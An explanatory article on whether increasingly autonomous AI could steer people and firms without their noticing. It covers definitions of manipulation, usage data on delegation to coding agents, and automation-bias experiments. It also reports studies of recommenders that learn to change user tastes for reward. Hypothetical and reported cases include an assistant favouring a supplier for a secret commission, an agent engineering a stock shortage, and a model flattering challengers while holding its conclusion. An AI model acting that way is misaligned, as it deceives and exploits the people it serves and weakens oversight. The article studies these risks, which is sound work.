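# Growing AI autonomy and the risk of unnoticed manipulation of people and firms

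## What is the worry, and what counts as manipulation?

AI manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often by hiding the AI system's aims or methods. The subject lies between AI safety and consumer protection, and it has grown as AI products have spread. People ask chat assistants what to buy and which news to believe. Firms let AI systems shortlist suppliers, sort job applications and place orders. The worry is that systems used in these ways could gradually change what people and organisations choose without anyone noticing.

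In that loose form the worry is hard to confirm or refute. It is easier to test as an argument with four premises:

1. Delegation: people and firms hand more and more decisions to AI systems, in steps so small that no single step looks like giving up control.
2. Divergence: those systems have, or come to acquire, aims that differ from the interests of the people who use them.
3. Unnoticed influence: the systems can move people's choices without the people noticing.
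4. No correction: competitors, regulators, auditors and the users' own experience all fail to catch the drift or reverse it.

If all four hold, choices gradually move away from the interests of the people who nominally make them, and the gap persists. The most far-reaching version is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that many small transfers of work and decisions to AI could end human influence over society.

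Each premise can be true or false on its own. A firm may leave all its purchasing to an assistant whose only aim is a good price. A car maker's sales chatbot has different aims from the customer's, but every customer knows it. A model may shift people's choices unnoticed in a laboratory when instructed to, even if no product on sale does so. Correction may even come from AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes agents that could serve as an "epistemic backstop", a defence against some kinds of manipulation and deception.

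Since the argument needs all four premises, moderate doubts about each one can make the conclusion unlikely. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion about a 41% chance. The premises are probably not independent, though. People don't complain about influence they never notice, so strong unnoticed influence would make correction less likely.

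### Models, agents and reward

A language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of text until it predicts well how a text continues. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. The company that runs the product, called the operator, can add standing instructions that the user never sees. An agent is an AI system that answers questions and also carries out tasks of several steps by taking actions, such as running commands or making purchases. An AI system's autonomy is how much it does or decides without a person approving each step. An assistant that proposes a supplier has little autonomy, while one that compares offers, orders and pays has a good deal. A person's autonomy, by contrast, is the capacity to act on their own reasons.

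Reward is the score a system's output receives during training, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. The score may represent clicks, sales or approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training assistants, people judge sample answers, and developers fit a reward function to these judgements and then train the model to score well on it.

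Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise its reward during training. An incentive doesn't prove that the system behaves that way, because training may be too short or the data too limited for it to learn the behaviour. But approval and sales are only proxies for what serves the user, so manipulation can raise a system's reward even when nobody asked for it.

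### Where the idea comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the divergence premise its classic form in a 1960 essay in *Science*. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not a "colorful imitation" of it. Such a machine could do damage without any ill will, and so fast that people would not understand what was happening until it was too late.

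In *March of the Machines* (1997), the British robotics researcher Kevin Warwick argued that people delegate to machines for economic gain, and that arms races push automation further than anyone would choose alone. He went on to predict a takeover by machines more intelligent than people, which he thought all but inevitable. John Durant objected in the *New Statesman* that people use machines, not the reverse. Medvedev and Aldasheva, writing in *Human Physiology* in 2000, added that people could turn other machines against any that rebelled, an early denial of the no-correction premise. Warwick's takeover depends on superior intelligence, however, whereas a shopper can be led to buy the wrong sleep programme without any machine rebelling.

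Daniel Susser's *Invisible Influence* (2019) started from the "choice architecture" of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take the food at eye level. Susser asked what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each customer. Websites and apps already adapt to each user in this way. He explained that people fail to notice because they stop paying attention to software that works, just as a person hammering attends to the nail and looks at the hammer only when it breaks. In one of his cases, the fitness app Garmin Connect responded to a day of few steps with a list of healthy work habits, one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

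In the same year, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that software which selects content to maximise clicks can succeed in two ways. It can learn what a person likes, or it can change the person so that their clicks are easier to predict. If the change works, the user's later satisfaction is poor evidence that the system served them well, because the system helped to produce the taste it now satisfies. Russell presented this as a consequence of the objective, and whether real platforms change their users in this way is a separate empirical question.

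Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who has worked on augmented reality since the 1990s, extended the idea from page layout to live conversation. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) treats conversational AI as a threat to people's control over their own beliefs. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes what he calls the AI manipulation problem as a four-step loop in which the system tries to influence a person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics, and repeats until it reaches its objective. The loop works like a thermostat, with the person in place of the house, cameras and microphones in place of the thermometer, and a sponsor's goal, such as selling the person a certain car, in place of the target temperature.

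Rosenberg also lists advantages the system has over a human salesperson. It may have a great deal of information about the person, who knows nothing about it. It can detect their emotions, while its own expressions are fabricated. It can also keep a record of which tactics worked last time and use them again under a different face. His chapter relies on scenarios and gives no measurements to support his forecast that the loop could become the most effective targeted manipulation ever developed. A good tutor also watches reactions and adjusts, so whether the loop is sinister depends on whose objective it serves.

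### An office assistant recommends a supplier

Suppose an office manager asks her firm's AI assistant which of two companies, Alder or Birch, should supply paper for the coming year. Alder costs 6% more and delivers a day sooner, but the firm keeps a month's stock, so faster delivery matters little. Alder also pays the assistant's operator a commission. The manager chooses Alder, though she would have chosen Birch without the assistant.

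That already counts as steering, which means any shift in a person's choice caused by an AI system, whether fair or unfair, noticed or not. The term does not imply blame. Identifying steering requires comparing the person's choice with what they would otherwise have done.

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice through communication, and it includes open and honest argument. The assistant might show both prices, disclose the commission and argue that quick delivery is worth 6%. The manager may be wrong to agree, but she can see the argument and reject it.

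*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines deception as a strategy aimed at getting someone to form a false belief. It would be deceptive for an assistant to say that Birch missed half its deliveries last year when Birch missed one. True statements can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and talks about real recent crashes. An assistant that reports Birch's one late delivery and omits Alder's five does the same.

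Manipulation is steering someone by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, often by hiding the aim or the method. It need not involve any falsehood. For example, an AI assistant could raise a contract with a manager at ten to six on a Friday, when the manager is tired, and show a countdown for a discount that really does expire. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

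Carroll and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, define coercion as limiting a person's acceptable choices to one. Coercion leaves the person's judgement intact. If the assistant accepts orders only for Alder and the firm has no other way to order, the manager can reason perfectly well and still end up with Alder.

Agents complicate this division because they can change the manager's situation instead of trying to influence her thinking directly. An agent in charge of the stockroom could let the paper run down to the last box, so that only next-day delivery will do. Everything it then tells her is true, and Alder is the sensible choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates the distinction with a man who feigns a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools the police officer who brings him in.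 The psychiatrist sees through him, but hospital rules force her to admit him anyway. Philosophers disagree on whether cases like the psychiatrist's count as manipulation. They matter either way when an agent has purchasing powers, because a transcript of its conversations would show nothing wrong.

### Three accounts of manipulation

In the most influential account, *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018), manipulation is at its core hidden influence, the covert subversion of someone's power to decide. A second tradition defines it as influence that bypasses a person's deliberation, as people once imagined subliminal advertising did. A third view, proposed by the philosopher Joel Rudinow in 1978, is that to manipulate someone is to influence them by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum,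 2019) combines concealment and weakness, describing manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits vulnerabilities in decision-making.

The accounts differ on whether the office assistant's conduct counts as manipulation. The last column below omits Rudinow's clause about deception to isolate his condition about weakness.

| What the assistant does | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reason? | Exploits a weakness? |
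|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks Alder first because of a secret commission; the manager compares both offers with care | Yes | Hardly | Only if she tends to favour the top of a list |
| Openly presses for Alder, day after day, until she gives in | No | No | Yes, if she is bad at resisting pressure |
| Honestly recommends Birch; she accepts without checking | No | Yes, on a loose reading | No |

Most people would call the assistant's conduct manipulative in the top two rows and innocent in the bottom one. Neither concealment nor bypassed reason separates the cases this way, and Klenk (2024) criticizes both criteria in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. Companies can manipulate customers with subscriptions that are easy to start and exhausting to cancel, even when the customers see exactly what is going on. Trust in a credible source bypasses conscious deliberation, but people couldn't get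 through a working day without it. Klenk adds that the concealment account leads to the wrong remedy, because if exposure ends manipulation by definition, victims become responsible for spotting it and the perpetrator's conduct is overlooked.

Carroll and colleagues disagree. They think covertness is probably a prerequisite, because people who know of an influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. The nagged manager does not fit this division well. She does not assent to the pressure, but Birch remains available throughout, so by their definition nobody has coerced her. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) take a more defensible position in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which is that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but fails for guilt trips and other emotional tactics.

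Experimenters still tend to define manipulation as something concealed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that discloses manipulation to chatbot users, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. Researchers can set a hidden objective and measure movement towards it, but finding out what users noticed is harder. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking them whether they noticed something can itself prompt them to say yes.

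A definition with an "or" in it, such as bypassing or exploiting judgement, covers all three rows of the table, provided that sensible trust does not count as a bypass. But such a definition does not identify a single feature that all manipulation shares. Klenk objects that a measure against one form may do nothing against another. In the office example, a label reading "Alder pays us a commission" helps the manager who did not know about the commission, but not the one who is worn out.

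Manipulation doesn't have to leave its target worse off. If an assistant used a fake deadline to push the manager towards Birch, the better choice, most accounts would still count that as manipulation. Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm is the loss of personal autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that nobody has shown such a loss and that showing it takes empirical testing. The four-premise argument doesn't depend on the autonomy claim, because paying 6% too much for paper is against the firm's interest on any theory of autonomy.

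### Can a machine without intentions manipulate?

Suppose the operator only runs automated tests. The software repeatedly tries two wordings of each recommendation and keeps the one that brings in more commission. After some months, the surviving version is the one with the Friday timing and the countdown. No person chose it, and nothing in the testing software represents a manager's tiredness. Klenk makes the same point about automated testing of web designs. The site's owner wants sales, and the winning design may be a trick even though nobody intended to trick anyone.

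One reason to call this manipulation is that the manager's position is the same whether a salesman devised the countdown or a test selected it. Ordinary usage also requires less intent from people than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marcia Baron, who holds that aiming to get one's way and being reckless about the means is enough. It also cites Kate Manne's example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to neglectful relatives and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. If Joan manipulates, conscious intention cannot be a requirement. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) leaves intent out of its definition of manipulation altogether.

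Klenk's own proposal defines manipulation as a kind of indifference. Influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and its means were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. An "aim" can be a function, such as a "watch next" button's function of keeping people watching, so the account covers machines without assuming they have minds.

The objection to these definitions is that they are too broad to separate manipulation from other kinds of influence. Kenton and colleagues grant that theirs may be. Klenk sees a similar danger in his, because a program that predicts text is arguably always indifferent to reasons, which would make every output of every language model manipulative. Franklin and colleagues want to keep intent in the definition so that it excludes accidental influence. Some philosophers therefore reserve manipulation proper for beings with intentions, and say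 that machines manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence. On deception, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* similarly doubts that assistants can literally intend to cause a false belief, but accepts that an assistant with the objective of satisfying its user may make statements that make it seem more helpful than it is.

Carroll and colleagues offer a way between the two. They say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition implies nothing about consciousness, and it suggests a test, which is to change what serves the objective and see whether the behaviour changes with it. In the office, the tester would move the commission from Alder to Birch. If the top place and the countdown also move to Birch, the pattern is not an accident. If nothing changes,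 the assistant may simply have a poor grasp of paper prices. The test is crude, because a fixed rule that ranks by commission would pass it without planning anything, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure intent.

That crudeness does little damage to the four-premise argument. Divergence requires outputs that systematically favour an aim other than the user's, and unnoticed influence requires that people's choices change without their seeing why. An observer can check for both without knowing what happens inside the machine. Intention matters for blame, but a machine's lack of it does not clear the people behind the machine. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a designer's intention can stand in for the system's, and that the legal test could instead be whether the harm was foreseeable, as it is in negligence cases. An operator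 who lets software keep whatever wording earns the most commission can foresee much of the resulting harm.

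## How much do people and firms already leave to AI, and how closely do they check it?

If the delegation premise is right, people give AI systems more autonomy as they get used to them, in steps too small to feel like giving up control. Software developers are the best group to test this on, because they adopted agents early and their tools record actions and approvals. A developer asks for a change, such as a repair to a login page, and a coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or gets stuck. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, asked the user by default to approve each action before it went ahead.

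### How long agents run, and who decides what

The fullest usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic models inside other companies' software. Anthropic timed each turn, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks part of it came from users trusting the tool more and giving it bigger jobs.

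"Longest" here means the 99.9th percentile, a turn longer than all but one in a thousand. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The typical user was still handing over small jobs, and the increase was in the longest turns. Even these got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

Approval habits differed more widely. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Part of that gap is due to the default setting, which was manual approval until the user changed it. Part of it may be due to selection, because developers who distrust agents are unlikely to reach a 750th session. Still, the rise was gradual, as one would expect if the premise is true.

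Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newcomers did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that experience doesn't simply lead to blind trust. Anthropic attributes the difference to how the two groups supervise. A newcomer who approves each command can refuse a bad one before it runs and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

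How reassuring that is depends on why people interrupt. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the same mix holds among experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or supply missing context in about 3% of turns. The records can't show whether anyone was watching the uninterrupted turns. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures are therefore evidence against the idea that people stop supervising altogether, but they don't show that people check closely.

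Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done), while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it). On average, Claude took about ten actions per instruction.

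Experts delegated more than novices. An expert's instruction typically set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Sessions by people of at least intermediate skill also ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. These results count against the view that delegation is a symptom of ignorance or laziness. However, some execution decisions have lasting effects, such as the choice of programming language, which a firm may have to keep using for years.

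There is less evidence about AI use outside programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that Anthropic sampled from other companies' software in the February study, while finance, sales and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most. A person appeared to have some involvement in 73% of the sampled actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The true share with human involvement is probably no higher than 73%, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Developers can run code to see whether it works, but most office work can't be checked that way, and checking a legal opinion or a financial forecast may take as much expertise as writing it.

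### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that new sessions for individual subscribers and teams would by default no longer ask for permission before each action. Instead, an automated check reviews the actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most Claude apps the following week, taking it well beyond programming.

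The company's main argument was that the permission prompts had stopped working. Users approved 97% of them, but that rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users rejected 39% of the work plans Claude asked them to approve. Evidently they do exercise judgement when they are asked once, about something they can read and have views on. A permission prompt, by contrast, shows a single technical command, and a developer may see hundreds of them in a day.

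To find out whether people would spot a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well however long the session had lasted.

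Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to welcome this result, because longer unattended runs make the product more useful to customers. The testers were also not working on their own projects. They had no database of their own to lose, so they may well have been more careless than developers at work. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore an unreliable guide to ordinary developers. The decline from 17% to 5% is more reliable, because the testers had no less at stake at the end of a session than at the beginning.

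Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, this was not an experiment, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

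Together, the figures suggest how delegation can advance without anyone deciding on it, because each step is a sensible response to the one before. A user is asked to approve a hundred harmless commands. Reading them carefully changes nothing, so it starts to feel like a waste of time, and the user clicks faster. Then the prompts themselves seem pointless, and the user writes a rule to skip them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of sessions began with the checks off. Finally, the vendor sees that human review catches little and changes the default for everyone.

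The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so a habit formed during testing can't be the whole explanation. Some may have already had the habit, or may not have understood the commands.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's, also offers a mode in which an automated reviewer replaces most prompts. Cursor reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all.

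### When the machine checks better than the person

Anthropic's figures strongly support leaving the checking to whatever does it best. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check let through. Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. A developer who insisted on approving every command would spend a good deal of time for very little extra safety.

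The reply works because the vendor and the user both want to prevent dangerous commands, such as one that deletes a customer's database. But the office manager's paper order from Alder, at 6% above Birch's price, destroys nothing, and she agreed to it herself, so a check against disasters would rightly let it pass. The operator could add a second check for value for money. If the commission from Alder shaped that check as well, though, it would approve the order too, however good it was at catching dangerous commands.

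Once a machine does the checking, the important question is whose aims the checker serves, which falls under the divergence premise. Anthropic's data don't measure this; they measure how well its check spots danger. Nothing in them suggests that the check favours the company over the user.

People still review plans and recommendations, and reject many of them. A system could steer those decisions only through its advice. Researchers have studied for decades how people treat advice from machines, and since 2025 several teams have run controlled experiments with chat assistants.

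### Doctors and planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

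Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendation on each case or ignore it, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

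Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unchanged. The other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Doctors given the altered versions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

That gap arose both because doctors in the second group followed some bad advice and because they lacked the good advice that the first group had. No group worked entirely without AI, so the trial's results don't show how much of the loss came from each.

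Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. As with the permission prompts, a run of good results came before a bad one.

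A warning can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI worked with a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how far to trust its recommendation in each case. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the uncertainty range ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The researchers computed the traffic light from the ratings of three language models from different families, so AI was still checking AI, but the doctors did not have to rely on ChatGPT's assessment of its own answer.

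The damage automation bias does in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as how readily people follow it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, about 2%. In 12 observations, or 0.2%, a pathologist did worse by adopting an AI error, and improvements outnumbered losses overall. In the experiments with planted errors, 30–50% of the advice was wrong, so they measure how susceptible people are but not how often AI errors mislead them in practice.

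That gives little reassurance about steering. A purchasing assistant could give excellent advice on everything except the few contracts that pay its operator a commission. Its overall error rate would be tiny, and its good record would make the manager less likely to check those contracts.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person stops reasoning and adopts a machine's answer as their own. Someone who uses a calculator, by contrast, hands over one step of a problem and stays in charge of the rest. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, using puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but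 it costs 5.

In the first experiment, some participants worked alone and others could ask ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to the rest. Those who could consult it did so on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Participants who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

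People rejected wrong advice more often when they were rewarded for correct answers and given feedback, but they still followed most of it. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. On the puzzles where the assistant was wrong, they got 45.5% right, while people under the same conditions got 64.2% right on a puzzle they had to solve alone. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more vulnerable to its errors, and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less vulnerable.

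Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their participants had presumably found ChatGPT useful before, and nobody had told them that someone had rigged it. It is sensible to follow a source that is usually right, as people do with doctors and dictionaries. The group that received feedback in the third experiment had less excuse, because its members learned after every puzzle whether their own answer was right and so could see when the advice had misled them.

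Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people decline to answer when they don't know, which the puzzle experiments did not. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let people decline. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI advice was almost always wrong.

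In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when AI was available. In a repeat with ready-made wrong answers, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. In the next experiment, confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Paying participants for accuracy again helped only partly. In one version they won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers, but they still declined to answer only 8% of the time with AI available, against 41% without it. The result was much the same when the advice appeared without being requested, as AI summaries now do at the top of search pages.

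Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was bad, sensible delegation can't explain the results. This is only partly convincing, because the participants couldn't know in advance that the advice was bad, and asking a chatbot about a film is reasonable. Their finding about "I don't know" still matters, because in an office, not knowing prompts someone to look up a figure or ask a colleague. If a fluent answer removes the feeling of not knowing, people lose that prompt to check.

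### Managers, consultants and recruiters

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the cognitive surrender experiments as important for anyone who manages people. Direct evidence on managers is scarcer. In the best-known experiment, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, had about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes the procedure. Each manager looked at a recent price chart and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Half then discussed the stock with colleagues, while the other half consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their forecast.

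The managers who had consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts of Nvidia's share price were worse than their first ones. Those who had talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. The result about accuracy is weak because every forecast was for the same share, and the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if its price had risen more. The change in the managers' outlook doesn't depend on what the price did. It is also more worrying for a firm, because a model may influence everyone who consults it in the same direction, while colleagues influence each other in different ways.

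Questioning the assistant may not be much of a check either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants challenged the model's recommendation, it produced more statistics in support. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept the same conclusion. The model used these sales tactics even though no sponsor stood to gain from its conclusion.

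Downes criticises the study because the model dates from 2023 and because he doubts that the task has a correct answer. Both objections are fair. The second is serious, because defending a reasonable view under pressure is not a fault. Even so, a consultant who wants to test an answer learns little from asking the system that produced it, and would learn more from the brands' accounts.

These experiments show that people often act on wrong advice without noticing the error, and that rewards, expertise and warnings reduce this but don't eliminate it. The experiments don't test manipulation, which would also require the errors to serve some aim. The researchers either made the advice wrong themselves or let the model answer, and nobody profited from what people decided.

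*BiasLab*, a 2026 paper on measuring bias in language models, summarises an experiment in which people chose between job candidates. Without AI, they picked candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When they first saw recommendations from a racially biased AI system, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, even though the system used no countdown or flattery. On most accounts of manipulation, a recruiter who simply trusts a biased ranking is the victim of a bad tool, not of manipulation. But the recruiter would have accepted the bias just as easily if someone had added it for money.

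## Can an AI system learn to manipulate when nobody told it to?

An AI system can acquire a bias without anyone adding it for money. As Russell argued, software rewarded for clicks can get more reward by changing people's tastes. Later researchers expressed his argument mathematically to work out when changing tastes increases the reward, and ran experiments to see whether systems learn to do this during training.

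### A two-day example

The standard mathematics of sequential decisions treats a person's wishes as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends it to cases where the system's actions can change those wishes. In a model of this kind, θ (theta) stands for a user's state of mind at a given moment, including their tastes, beliefs and mood. The system takes an action a, such as showing an article, and earns a reward r(θ, a) that depends on both. The action also influences θ at the next step.

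Suppose a news app shows a user one item a day for two days and earns one point per click. The user clicks on local news (A) with probability 0.5 and on celebrity gossip (B) with probability 0.4. But seeing gossip once gives the user a taste for it, which raises the probability of a click on B to 0.7.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| A | B | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
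| B | A | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| B | B | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 |

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 expected clicks for A with 0.4 for B and shows A. It makes the same choice the next day, for a total of 1.0. A system that looks two steps ahead compares whole plans and shows B twice, for a total of 1.1, because it loses 0.1 of a click on the first day but gains 0.2 on the second. Nobody told it to cultivate a taste for gossip, and its objective doesn't mention one. The advantage grows with time, and over ten days showing B throughout yields 6.7 expected clicks, compared with 5.0 for A.

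These numbers can't show whether the app has wronged the user. If the example used jazz instead of gossip, the same numbers would describe a music service that broadened someone's taste. By the user's original taste, seeing A twice is worth 1.0 and seeing B twice is worth 0.8, but by the taste the user ends up with, seeing B twice is worth 1.4. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single plan is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. The app manipulates the user if it bypasses or exploits their judgement, and the model doesn't represent whether it does.

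Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this example. Suppose a permanent change in θ would let the system earn a higher average reward afterwards than it ever could without the change. If the system plans far enough ahead, every best plan includes making the change, because the system loses reward only while bringing it about and the gain keeps accumulating afterwards.

Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the app less later. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose such headlines every time, while one that plans further ahead may avoid them. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

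There is no obviously better objective, either. Carroll and colleagues compared eight and concluded that each either invites undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A system that serves a person's initial preferences may keep the person from outgrowing them, while one that serves the preferences they end up with has an incentive to change them. A third option is to allow only influence that every possible version of the person would prefer to no influence, but in several of their examples that leaves the system doing nothing.

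They also argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles catering to the tastes people end up with. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so one that wins them over through flattery or omission can score as well as one that deserves a high score.

### Early experiments on simulated audiences

All of this concerns the best possible plans, which a trained system may never find. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) published the first tests of whether training finds them. They pointed out that an incentive to change users may exist but stay "hidden", meaning the system behaves as if it weren't there.

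In one test, a simple learner chose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned it half a point more in the current round but lowered its score in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the learner to consider only the current round, so it should have defected every time, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, giving up points in the current round for more in the next, although nobody had changed the reward. This happened partly because the selection step worked over a longer period than the single round each learner considered.

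Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in a toy news recommender. With the selection step, its predictions became accurate sooner, but the simulated readers' interests also moved faster and further. They had built the simulation so that recommendations would change readers somewhat, and they tested whether selection increased the change. It did so only among recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%, so a test on weaker ones would have missed the effect.

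Commercial development often includes a similar step. A company may test several versions of an assistant for a month and keep the one with the best metrics. It is then selecting for results over the whole month, even if it trained each version to optimize only one reply ahead.

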